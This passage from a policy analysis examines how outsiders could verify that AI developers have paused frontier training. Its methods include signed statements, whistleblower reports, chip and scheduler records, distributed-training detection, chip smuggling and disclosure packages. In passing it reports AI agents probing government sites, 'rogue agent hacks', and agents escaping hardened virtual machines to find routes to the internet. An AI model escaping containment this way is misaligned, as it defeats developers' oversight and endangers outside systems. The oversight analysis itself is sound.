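Sarbanes-Oxley, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, is again the model for such statements. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the violation is willful. No comparable law covers statements about a training pause. A false statement to a private verifier might lead to a lawsuit, but it wouldn't carry the criminal penalties for lying to a federal agency. Liability should match what each person can know, so an engineer can answer for the clusters she sees, but only a senior executive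 can reasonably sign for the whole company.

An employee's refusal to sign can be informative. Suppose that 2% of employees at an honest company would refuse, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, and that 30% of those who knew about a secret run would. If five employees are asked and each decides independently, the chance of at least one refusal is 10% at an honest company and 83% at a cheating company where all five know about the run. A verifier who initially put the chance of cheating at 20% would raise it to 68% after at least one refusal and lower it to 4% if all five signed.

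That calculation fails if the signatories don't know about the run. A cheating company could pick five people who had never heard of the run, and all five would sign honestly. The verifier should choose the signatories itself, mostly from the jobs in the table above, and replace some of the signatories each time.

Managers can also pressure people to sign, for example by hinting that it could affect their next bonus. It helps if employees send their answers privately, can choose "I am not in a position to know", and can trust the verifier not to tell the company who refused. If the company suddenly transfers someone the verifier has chosen, the verifier should interview that person.

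Scher considers signed statements from employees cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. A state running a secret project could order people to sign. The statements are better suited to a company whose staff can resign and find another job within weeks.

### What makes secret research visible

Some pauses would forbid research as well as training, and research leaves fewer traces. Scher studies how governments could check such a ban under an international agreement. He cites an analysis of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or around 10²¹ FLOP each. At the chip speed assumed earlier, eight H100s would do that much computation in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

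Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers need them because many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale. Few people have the right skills. Scher puts the number of researchers worth monitoring at roughly tens of thousands, as long as people still do most of the work. Researchers also tend to keep notes, code and results, which inspectors could find. If governments made the research a crime, he guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls that figure speculative.

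Scher lists 28 mechanisms. For finding secret projects, he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective. Several others could also help to check a pause:

- **Interviews.** Inspectors question researchers about their recent work, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility.
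- **AI-assisted code review.** An AI system reads the developer's code, experiment logs and research documents and reports only possible violations, so that human inspectors don't see trade secrets. The verifier has to make sure that the system sees all the code and that nobody has tricked or sabotaged it.
- **Search warrants.** Inspectors search buildings, files and computers, possibly with approval from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice that a country can't refuse, but no member has ever used that right.
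- **Records on request.** The company keeps meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and hands over whichever ones the inspectors choose.

Scher also includes lie detectors, although scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look. During a pause, that would mean questioning many honest people because the test wrongly flagged them.

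Interviews and record requests could start quickly in a voluntary pause, since the developer can agree to both by contract. Breaking a promise isn't usually a crime, so a judge would need some other suspected offense, such as fraud, to issue a search warrant. The developer could agree to unannounced searches instead, but could still refuse one and accept the damage to its reputation.

Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for surveillance or political repression. He considers whistleblowing one of the least risky, because it doesn't require monitoring people who have done nothing wrong. He is unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify. The hardest problem is a secret data center, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves and the project no longer needs many human experts.

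### Testing a report

Some reports will be wrong. If a company has 5,000 employees and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of mistakenly reporting a violation during the pause, the chance of at least one mistaken report is 92%. An engineer might see 10,000 busy chips and not know that they are running permitted evaluations. Others might lie, such as a dismissed employee who wants revenge or an investor who has bet that the company's shares will fall. Rewards for reporting encourage both true and false reports. SB 53 and the Senate bill protect employees who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong.

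A useful report contains details that the verifier can check. Suppose an employee says that 20,000 chips in one building have been pretraining a new model for 30 days. That would take 14.4 million chip-hours and amount to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the limit for all training in the clause drafted earlier. In the sample account of a developer's chip-hours given earlier, only 11 million were unexplained, so some of the declared hours would also have to be false. The verifier could proceed as follows:

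1. Obtain scheduler records and power readings for every site, so that the request doesn't reveal which building is under suspicion.
2. Visit that building and several others, chosen at random, on the same day.
3. Compare the declared work with the meters and re-run a sample of it.
4. Interview cluster engineers from all the buildings separately, including some who have recently changed jobs.
5. Ask the company to explain any mismatch before accusing it in public.

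Checking several buildings also protects the employee, because the company can't tell whether the inspection is routine or a response to a report. If only ten people knew about the run, a question about only the building where it took place could be enough to identify the source.

The employee could also give the verifier a checkpoint's hash, which wouldn't expose the weights. The verifier could then hash the files in the developer's storage and look for a match. A match would show that the checkpoint exists, and the checkpoint's training history might show whether the run was forbidden. Without a match, the report could still be true, since the developer may have moved or deleted the file. A copy of the checkpoint would be stronger evidence, but making it would expose the employee to prosecution and the weights to theft, so a verifier shouldn't ask for one.

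## Could training continue through affiliates, partners or overseas clusters?

A verifier could check every declared chip, interview the right engineers and still miss a training run at another company or in another country. The clause drafted earlier covers "the Developer, its affiliates and anyone training on its behalf, on any chips in any country". But companies could argue about what an affiliate is, or about whether a partner trained a model for the developer or for itself. More precise wording would help in four cases:

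| Where training could continue | Records that could expose it | Wording that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary or joint venture | Company registers, accounts, staff transfers, access rights to the developer's code | "Any company in which the Developer holds at least 20%, or whose training it can direct" |
| A partner that licenses the model back | Licenses, payments, transfers of weights or data, staff working at the partner | "The Developer will not use or sell any model that another company trained beyond these limits during the pause with the Developer's weights, code, data, staff or money" |
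| Chips abroad | Cloud invoices, leases, export licenses, chip makers' sales records | "Any chips that the Developer or its affiliates own, lease, rent or can use remotely" |
| Many smaller sites | All of the above for each site, and regular data transfers between sites | "All training that contributes to a model counts toward its limit, however many sites share the work" |

### Affiliates and joint ventures

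Legal definitions of an affiliate usually depend on control. California's SB 53, for example, counts a company as an affiliate if it controls the developer, the developer controls it, or the same owner controls both. A joint venture that two companies own equally might fall outside this definition, because neither controls it alone. The table therefore sets its threshold at a 20% stake, the level at which accountants normally presume an investor has significant influence.

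The 20% rule should apply to companies the developer owns but not to its shareholders. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, so a rule that also covered shareholders would count Microsoft's own models toward OpenAI's limit.

Listed American companies publish the names of their significant subsidiaries, but they may leave out small ones, and a new company with no revenue could count as small. The verifier might learn more from staff records. If 20 pretraining engineers move to a joint venture in the first week of a pause, the verifier should ask what they are doing there. It should also find out which outsiders can open the developer's code and checkpoints.

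### Partners that license a model back

One company can easily continue training another's model, as Cursor did when it built its coding models on a Chinese checkpoint. A partner could do the same during a pause and license the result to the developer afterward. The partner might truthfully say it wanted the model for its own products, so a verifier would struggle to prove that it had trained "on behalf of" the developer. The verifier could more easily check whether the developer supplied weights, engineers or money.

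The ban on using such a model has to outlast the pause, because otherwise the companies could sign the license the day after the pause ends. Licensed models could also be covered by the rule suggested earlier, which requires every model released in the year after the pause to have a training history going back to the pause.

One developer's agreement, however it's worded, can't bind another company that trains with its own resources. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic and trains Gemini. Anthropic could promise not to help with Gemini, but it couldn't promise that Google would pause.

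### Chips abroad

Renting chips abroad leaves invoices, but they can be small compared with a frontier developer's other bills. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 H100s for three months would cost about $53 million, less than 0.5% of what Anthropic took in during one quarter of 2026. Financial auditors often treat errors of that size as immaterial, so a pause verifier would have to search the invoices itself rather than rely on a financial audit.

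Export licenses are another possible record. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the US Commerce Department said shipments of advanced chips to five countries would require licenses, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. The license files might therefore contain little about an American developer's own clusters in those countries.

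Export licenses also wouldn't show who uses the chips remotely. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that cloud providers could cross-check their customers if export rules were extended to cloud access. The verifier may also need the host government's permission to enter a site abroad.

### How one model can train at many sites

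Companies have a legitimate reason to spread training over several sites, because enough electricity is hard to find in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, but Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such company projects from community projects that train models over the internet. Most of the public evidence comes from the community projects.

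The main obstacle is communication between the copies of a model, which normally exchange corrections after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, a method that needs far less communication:

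1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on different data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. The system averages how far the M copies have moved from the starting weights: Δ = (1/M) × the sum of (old weights − new weights at each site).
4. It uses this average to update the shared weights, sends them to every site and starts again.

Running up to 500 training steps between exchanges of updates cut communication by up to 500-fold, with only a small loss in performance. Later versions of the method also compress the updates and send them in pieces while training continues.

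The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase reduced efficiency by the same factor, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data center to get the same result.

The loss may be smaller for a few large sites. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion weights with eight groups of chips and matched the results of ordinary training. Their method uses about one-hundredth of the bandwidth and lets groups with different generations of chips work at different speeds. A developer could therefore combine older chips in one place with newer ones in another, so a verifier shouldn't ignore a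 site because its chips are old or don't match the rest.

Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because the sites that generate attempts can use slightly outdated weights. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, using more than 800 nodes, each one participant's computer or group of chips. Generating attempts took four times as much compute as training on them.

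### How far behind are distributed runs?

The table compares several training runs done over the internet with the hypothetical frontier run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Where the developers didn't report their compute, the figure comes from the 6 × N × D rule.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | How much larger the frontier run is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s | 2,000 times |
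| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors | 400 times |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | 250 times |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 nodes, mostly consumer chips | 4,700 times |

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience the largest distributed pretraining run so far, but Covenant-72B later overtook it. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each group trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B slightly outscored Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, on a broad knowledge test but did worse on several others. *ImportAI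 449* (2026) describes it as the kind of model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

Distributed training loses more efficiency on consumer chips. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pluralis-8B training run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a centralized system of H100s would have. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, but the model ended up almost as good as one trained centrally.

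Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in distributed training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because it would be hard to assemble enough chips. Even at its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have supplied only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

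Today's volunteer networks are therefore a poor way to break a pause on frontier training. They are also easy to notice, because a developer could hardly recruit hundreds of strangers and keep the run secret. Covenant-72B coordinated its participants through a public blockchain, and Pluralis-8B had a public dashboard.

But the gap is less reassuring when the developer is rich. The internet projects are small mainly because they have few chips, while a frontier developer could connect several sites with thousands of chips each. More sites would also give a verifier more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the verifier would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site were 1%, the verifier's overall chance would be 18%.

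### When a cluster becomes too small to find

*How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 paper by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, examines how small a cluster can be before a government can no longer enforce limits on it. They argue that enforcement requires stopping violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored ones, and finding capacity that is already hidden. They expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first of these to fail as the clusters that need limits get smaller.

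By one estimate, data centers become hard to spot below about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, which need about 10 megawatts. A data center that size usually has cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one study of satellite images, a classifier found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

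Electricity records have a similar limit. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Other businesses also draw steady power, including 137 large cryptocurrency mining sites that the US government has identified.

Whether the breaking point is low enough depends on the rule. At the chip speed assumed earlier, this is what a single cluster could do in a three-month pause:

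| Cluster | Training in 89 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days |
| 100 H100s | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 9.5 months |

During the pause, a cluster at the breaking point could complete only a quarter of the hypothetical frontier run, but that would still be three times the clause's limit for all training combined. A cluster a tenth that size could still exceed the limit for one model. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set hard limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach the highest limit.

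The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide clusters. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies might be better at finding them than public research suggests.

### How falling costs move the breaking point

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a cluster of 10,000 H100s that would take about 350 days to complete the hypothetical frontier run now could train an equally good model in about 115 days a year from now, and in under 40 days a year after that. A verifier with the same satellites would still find the same buildings, but would also have to consider smaller ones, because they could hold enough chips to train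 such a model.

As chips improve, a 10-megawatt building can train a larger model without looking any different from outside. Low-communication training also makes training harder to detect, because a developer can split a run across several small buildings instead of using one large one.

An open project called Marin illustrates what a small site can do. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) ("Stanford launches Marin project to train a 535-billion-parameter model with the whole process public") reports that Marin's latest run, which began in August, uses 11 racks of Nvidia chips for about three months. Those 792 chips are equivalent to roughly 2,000 H100s, a fifth of the breaking point. The run needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times the clause's limit for one model.

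Marin's earlier switch to a design that uses only some of the model's weights on each token made training 3.6 times faster in practice, according to Hall (2026) in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. Marin publishes its code and training data, so other developers can copy such improvements.

This trend is a bigger problem for a long pause than for a short one. At the same assumed rate, the compute needed would fall by about a quarter in three months, but nearly 60,000-fold over a ten-year treaty. Under such a treaty, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold or restrict research as well.

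### Finding undeclared clusters

New chips are easiest to track in the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the necessary memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. In the worst case, governments could stop production. If a registry covered every new chip, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

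That search could be difficult. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips made worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to their owners. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips, each as powerful as an H100 and all working together, could finish the hypothetical frontier run in three and a half days. There is no sign that anyone controls that many hidden chips, but the records can't rule out a cluster of that size or much smaller ones.

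Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. At the time, Epoch AI had matched only 15% of them to specific buildings, though its database has grown since.

Intelligence agencies could look for clusters that other methods miss by recruiting informants or intercepting messages. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can do this without the other side's cooperation, but the results are harder for third parties to check. To convince others that a foreign cluster existed, an American official might have to reveal how the agency knew about it.

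Inspectors could confirm whether the building exists, but its owner could say the chips were running models for customers. The inspectors would then have to tell training from inference.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

US export controls give the government a reason to track advanced chips, but they also give smugglers a reason to hide where the chips go. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases in which defendants allegedly used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Nvidia chips to China. The agency that enforces the controls has comparatively little money for enforcement. EconoTimes counts five cases and reports relabeled goods and transit points in Southeast Asia.

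More charges followed on 8 December, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a case against three people. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported the same day that prosecutors had accused an executive working on behalf of the company Megaspeed of conspiring to divert servers to China. These are allegations that a court may reject.

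At about $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $400 million would buy 10,000 chips, enough for one cluster at the breaking point. The true total would be 100,000 chips if investigators caught a tenth of all smuggling, or 20,000 if they caught half. We can't tell from the court cases which is closer, because they include only the smuggling that investigators found. But the cases suggest that relying on sales records alone can miss thousands of chips.

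The cases also suggest that inspectors need to look at more than paperwork and running data centers. According to EconoTimes, one inspection involved 2,107 servers. At eight chips per server, which is common, that would be almost 17,000 chips. Chips stored in a warehouse give off no heat, so satellites wouldn't help find them. Prosecutors may also take years to bring a case.

A paused developer's undeclared chips could be easier to find than smuggled ones if the developer has agreed to open its contracts and accounts, and harder if it hasn't. A smuggler has to break the law to get chips, but an American developer can legally rent them from a foreign cloud company, so customs officers and prosecutors would have no reason to look.

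## What could a pausing developer disclose to be believed?

A developer knows about all the chips it rents abroad, including those that customs officers may never hear about. If it wants outsiders to believe it has paused, it can disclose its contracts, chip records and plans without waiting for a law or an inspector. Some of these disclosures would persuade a skeptical rival much more than others.

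### Which disclosures count as evidence

A disclosure is useful if it is much harder to make when the developer is breaking the pause. In terms of the odds that the developer is keeping its promise,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the disclosure if the pause is kept) / (chance of the disclosure if it is broken)

A press release is very weak evidence that a developer has paused. A disclosure is stronger evidence if a developer that was still training in secret would have to forge records that another company also holds, or give up chips it needs for the secret run.

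*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, calls for a developer to pause some of its work if its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too, and they resume only after meeting safety thresholds. One version is completely voluntary and relies on public pressure, which can work only if the public can find out who has really stopped.

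### Eight disclosures compared

The costs below are for a developer with 100,000 chips that pauses for six weeks. They are rough estimates.

| Disclosure | Cost | Secrecy lost | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated statement of scope | Almost none | Little | Very easy |
| Total chips and their use by category | Some staff time | A lot, since it shows research priorities | Easy, unless cloud providers' meters have to match |
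| Hash of the latest checkpoint | Almost none | None | Easy, by hashing an old checkpoint |
| Canceled or resold compute | Up to $250 million | Some | Hard if the buyer is independent |
| Staff moved to other work | Slower research | Little | Fairly easy |
| Auditor's opinion | Under $1 million | Little to the public, a lot to the auditor | Hard if the auditor chooses which records to check |
| Advance notice of resumption | Less flexibility | Some, since rivals learn the schedule | Very easy |
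| Promise to report exceptions | Occasional embarrassment | Little | Very easy |

The statement of scope, the notice and the promise to report exceptions are almost worthless as evidence, but the rest of the evidence depends on them. If a developer gives no dates, for example, a checkpoint from mid-December can't contradict its claim. Or suppose a developer has promised to report exceptions within 48 hours, and an engineer accidentally lets a job run past the agreed limit. Outsiders can treat the overrun as a mistake if the developer reports it on time, but they have good reason to treat it as a violation if an inspector finds it a month later.

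A pausing developer could disclose that it has moved staff to other work, which is a real sacrifice. According to Rojas, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security work before it announced that over 100 more would follow. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post counted these moves among several sacrifices that made the announcement more than a delay. The moves are good evidence of the company's priorities but weaker evidence that a training run has stopped, because a secret run might need only about ten people who know what it is, and a cheating developer could move 100 others.

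Reselling compute is more convincing. In six weeks, 100,000 chips provide about 101 million chip-hours, worth some $250 million at the rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour used earlier. If the developer resold them to an unrelated company, it would recover part of the money, and the buyer and the cloud provider could confirm who had used the chips. A cheating developer could do this only if it had enough other chips for its secret run. The verifier would still have to make sure the buyer wasn't training a model for the developer.

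### A package for a six-week delay

Suppose a developer announces on 1 December 2026 that it will not begin pretraining its next model before 12 January 2027. It rents its 100,000 chips from cloud providers and already hosts a team of evaluators, as Anthropic does. It could disclose the following with tools that exist today:

1. On 1 December, the developer publishes the exact start and end times and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining any one model, whether the job starts from fresh weights or an old checkpoint. It lists the work that will continue, such as reinforcement learning (RL), and promises to report exceptions within 48 hours.
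2. On the same day, it publishes one hash that covers its latest checkpoints, its list of clusters, and the training schedule and chip reservations from before it decided on the delay. The evaluators can read all of these files.
3. Every day, the developer gives the evaluators a copy of its scheduler records. The cloud providers send their own usage records directly to the evaluators.
4. Every week, the evaluators choose 59 chip-hours at random, find the job that each belongs to, and check its code, data and checkpoints.
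5. By 5 January, the developer announces whether it will start pretraining on 12 January or extend the delay.
6. On 12 January, it sets the new model's starting weights using a random number that a public service published that morning.
7. By 26 January, the evaluators publish their opinion. They state whether the developer kept to the limit, what share of the chip-hours they could account for, roughly how much went to RL, and which requests the developer refused.
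8. A year later, the developer publishes the exact figures.

The weekly samples add up to 354 checks. If all of them pass, the evaluators can be 95% confident that false records cover less than about 0.85% of the chip-hours, provided a check always exposes a false record. That share could support 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, close to the published limit. For a developer with a million chips, the same number of checks could miss ten times as much training, about a tenth of the hypothetical frontier run.

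The old schedule and reservations address the suspicion that the developer had no pretraining planned for December anyway. If the cloud providers have no matching booking, the evaluators would have to rely on internal messages and interviews, and they should state this in their opinion.

A developer that delays a new model has no checkpoint of it to hash on the first day, but it can use the public random number to show that training started later. Software generates a model's starting weights from a number called a seed. If the developer uses the number that the public service publishes on 12 January as the seed, it can't have begun training from those weights any earlier, because nobody could have known the number in advance. The evaluators can regenerate the starting weights and later re-run a sample of the training steps to check that the finished model came from them. This requires almost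 nothing of the developer until the re-runs.

It wouldn't reveal a different model that the developer had trained in secret, though. It also doesn't work for a pause in RL, which usually starts from an existing model.

Six evaluators working for eight weeks at $400,000 a year each would cost about $370,000. The developer's engineers and the cloud providers would also have to do some work, but the total should stay below $1 million. The package has no inspectors at the data centers because nobody has recruited them yet, so it depends on the list of clusters being complete. A named executive should sign a statement that it is.

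### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Two weeks for one halt, with no start or end date | Restart date given 22 days late | "From November to January" |
| What stopped | RL on the latest models intended for release, the largest planned RL run and many Astra jobs | Training of the latest models | Pretraining of the next model |
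| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Not specified when it announced the pause | Smaller-scale research and development |
| Condition for restarting | More evidence of alignment and tested safeguards | Confidence in additional safeguards | Enough progress on safety and security |
| Outside check of the pause | None published | None published | None published |

OpenAI's August statement is the most detailed of the three about what stopped. It also mentions that, right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of job before letting it resume. A table of those decisions, with dates and rough chip-hours, would have made the pause much easier to check. Most of the statement describes new safeguards, which OpenAI could have built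 without stopping training.

OpenAI announced its pause in September while it was still under way, which let outsiders look for contrary evidence. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell when that condition has been met, so the company needed to announce the restart promptly, but it did not.

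Outsiders had no chance to check an earlier pause at Anthropic because the company disclosed it only after it was over. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, and disclosed the pause around the beginning of September.

The November announcement was better because Anthropic disclosed the delay while it was still going on and said when it expected to start pretraining. According to Rojas, Amodei also admitted in a footnote that smaller-scale research would let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. A company interested only in praise would probably have left that out. But Anthropic didn't give an exact restart date and said it might extend the delay, so outsiders won't know in mid-January whether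 training has begun unless Anthropic tells them.

Anthropic could add most of the package quickly. Its outside evaluators have permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), and METR has already reviewed internal data on training compute and headcount. Anthropic has also published general figures on how it divides its compute. It would mainly need to give METR the records for these weeks and let it publish a verdict. OpenAI would have more to do, although it wrote in August that it intended to involve external organizations.

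### How the evidence adds up

Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer is keeping its pause, which makes the odds 4 to 1. The evaluators then compare a sample of the scheduler records with the developer's checkpoints. A compliant developer would pass this check 95% of the time and a violator 30% of the time. After a pass, the odds are

4 × 0.95 / 0.30 ≈ 12.7

or a probability of about 93%. Now suppose the cloud providers' meters provide a second check with the same pass rates, and that fooling the first check doesn't make it any easier to fool the second. After another pass, the odds are

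12.7 × 0.95 / 0.30 ≈ 40

or about 98%.

The second check adds almost nothing if it uses the same data as the first. Suppose the developer instead hires an accounting firm to read the scheduler records the evaluators already approved. A violator whose forged records fooled the evaluators might fool the accountants 97% of the time, while a compliant developer would pass 99% of the time. The odds of compliance rise only from 12.7 to 12.9, so the probability stays at about 93%, even though the developer now has two favorable opinions.

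| Result | Probability that the pause is kept |
|---|---|
| No checks | 80% |
| Passes the first check | 93% |
| Also passes an independent second check | 98% |
| Also passes a second check of the same data | 93% |
| Passes the first check but fails an independent second one | 48% |

A failed check has a larger effect than a passed one because honest developers rarely fail. But if the two checks are independent, an honest developer still has about a 10% chance of failing at least one. The rival should therefore wait for the evaluators to investigate a failure before resuming its own training.

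Interviews, written answers and internal documents from a developer are not independent evidence, because they share a source. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, all the nonpublic evidence it received, in all three forms, came from Anthropic. That was a sensible way to review a report, and the interviews could have exposed contradictions. But during a pause, a company that wanted to deceive METR could prepare the documents and answers together. The package therefore relies on cloud providers' records.

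Even those records aren't fully independent of the scheduler, because both cover only the chips on the list. If the 30% of violators who pass the first check pass because they train on unlisted chips, they will pass the second check too. The probability then stays at about 93% no matter how many times the evaluators examine the listed chips. Searching the developer's invoices or questioning its finance staff would be more useful than taking another sample.

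### Rivals

A developer might object that the package would show competitors how it divides its compute, how much RL it does and when its next model is due. That would be a serious disadvantage for a company whose lead is only a few months, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's report.

The developer can avoid most of this drawback by publishing ranges. It could say that 60% to 70% of its chip-hours served customers and give the exact figure only to the evaluators. But a range can hide a training run. For a developer with a million chips, the hypothetical frontier run would use about 8% of the chip-hours in six weeks, so it could fit within that ten-point range. The public can accept broad ranges for permitted work only if the evaluators publish a precise upper limit on the hours they couldn't explain.

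Delayed publication also helps. The developer can hash the complete records now and release them after a year, when the details are less useful to competitors. The hash would show that it hadn't changed the records since. But a rival has to decide within weeks whether to continue its own pause, so it can't wait a year for a verdict.

A developer gives up less by disclosing if its competitors disclose too. In his November essay, Amodei argues that good practices spread between AI companies partly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. That might work for pause disclosures too, but Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and a rival could instead study the published figures and reveal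 nothing.

### Attackers

A public list of clusters would help spies and saboteurs choose targets, and a detailed account of why a company paused could reveal weaknesses it hasn't fixed.

Checking a pause doesn't require the developer to publish any of this, because whether training stopped is a separate question from how a model escaped its test environment. The developer can explain the escape after repairing the fault, as OpenAI did in October. OpenAI's post announcing its restart described how its own agents had attacked the new training environment, including by escaping from hardened virtual machines and finding new routes to the internet.

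Only the evaluators should receive the list of clusters and the detailed chip records. They should read these files on the developer's systems and take away only their results, so that they don't become a target themselves.

### Selective disclosure

A developer can mislead people with true statements by leaving out inconvenient facts. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, have this problem, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Ball argues that a report's length doesn't show whether it is complete.

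In the August risk report, for example, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but according to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". During a pause, a developer could similarly say that it had stopped its largest training run without disclosing that its second-largest was still going.

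Letting the developer choose which auditor's opinion to publish would be worse. Suppose a violator secretly hires three auditors, each of whom it has an independent 30% chance of fooling, and publishes only a favorable opinion. Its chance of getting at least one favorable opinion is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the rival knows that developers do this, a favorable opinion should raise its confidence in the pause from 80% to only 86%, rather than the 93% it would reach with a single auditor. The developer should therefore name the auditor on the first day and agree that the opinion will be published even if it is unfavorable.

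The developer should also agree to a list of disclosures on the first day, so that a missing item counts as evidence of a violation. Without an agreed list, a rival might never notice that something was missing. Suppose an honest developer would withhold one of the agreed items 10% of the time, perhaps because of a customer's contract, and a violator would withhold it 60% of the time. If the item is missing, a rival that was 80% confident the developer was honest should lower its confidence to 40%.

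A trusted third party can judge whether an omission matters. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. In November, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. A pause report could include a similar table, which would be shorter because the evaluators would have a narrower question to answer.

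A developer can also make confidential disclosures to a government, but the government still needs a way to check them. The White House official quoted by Axios could confirm what OpenAI had said about delaying Astra. To confirm that OpenAI had stopped any training, the administration would have needed someone to inspect the records.
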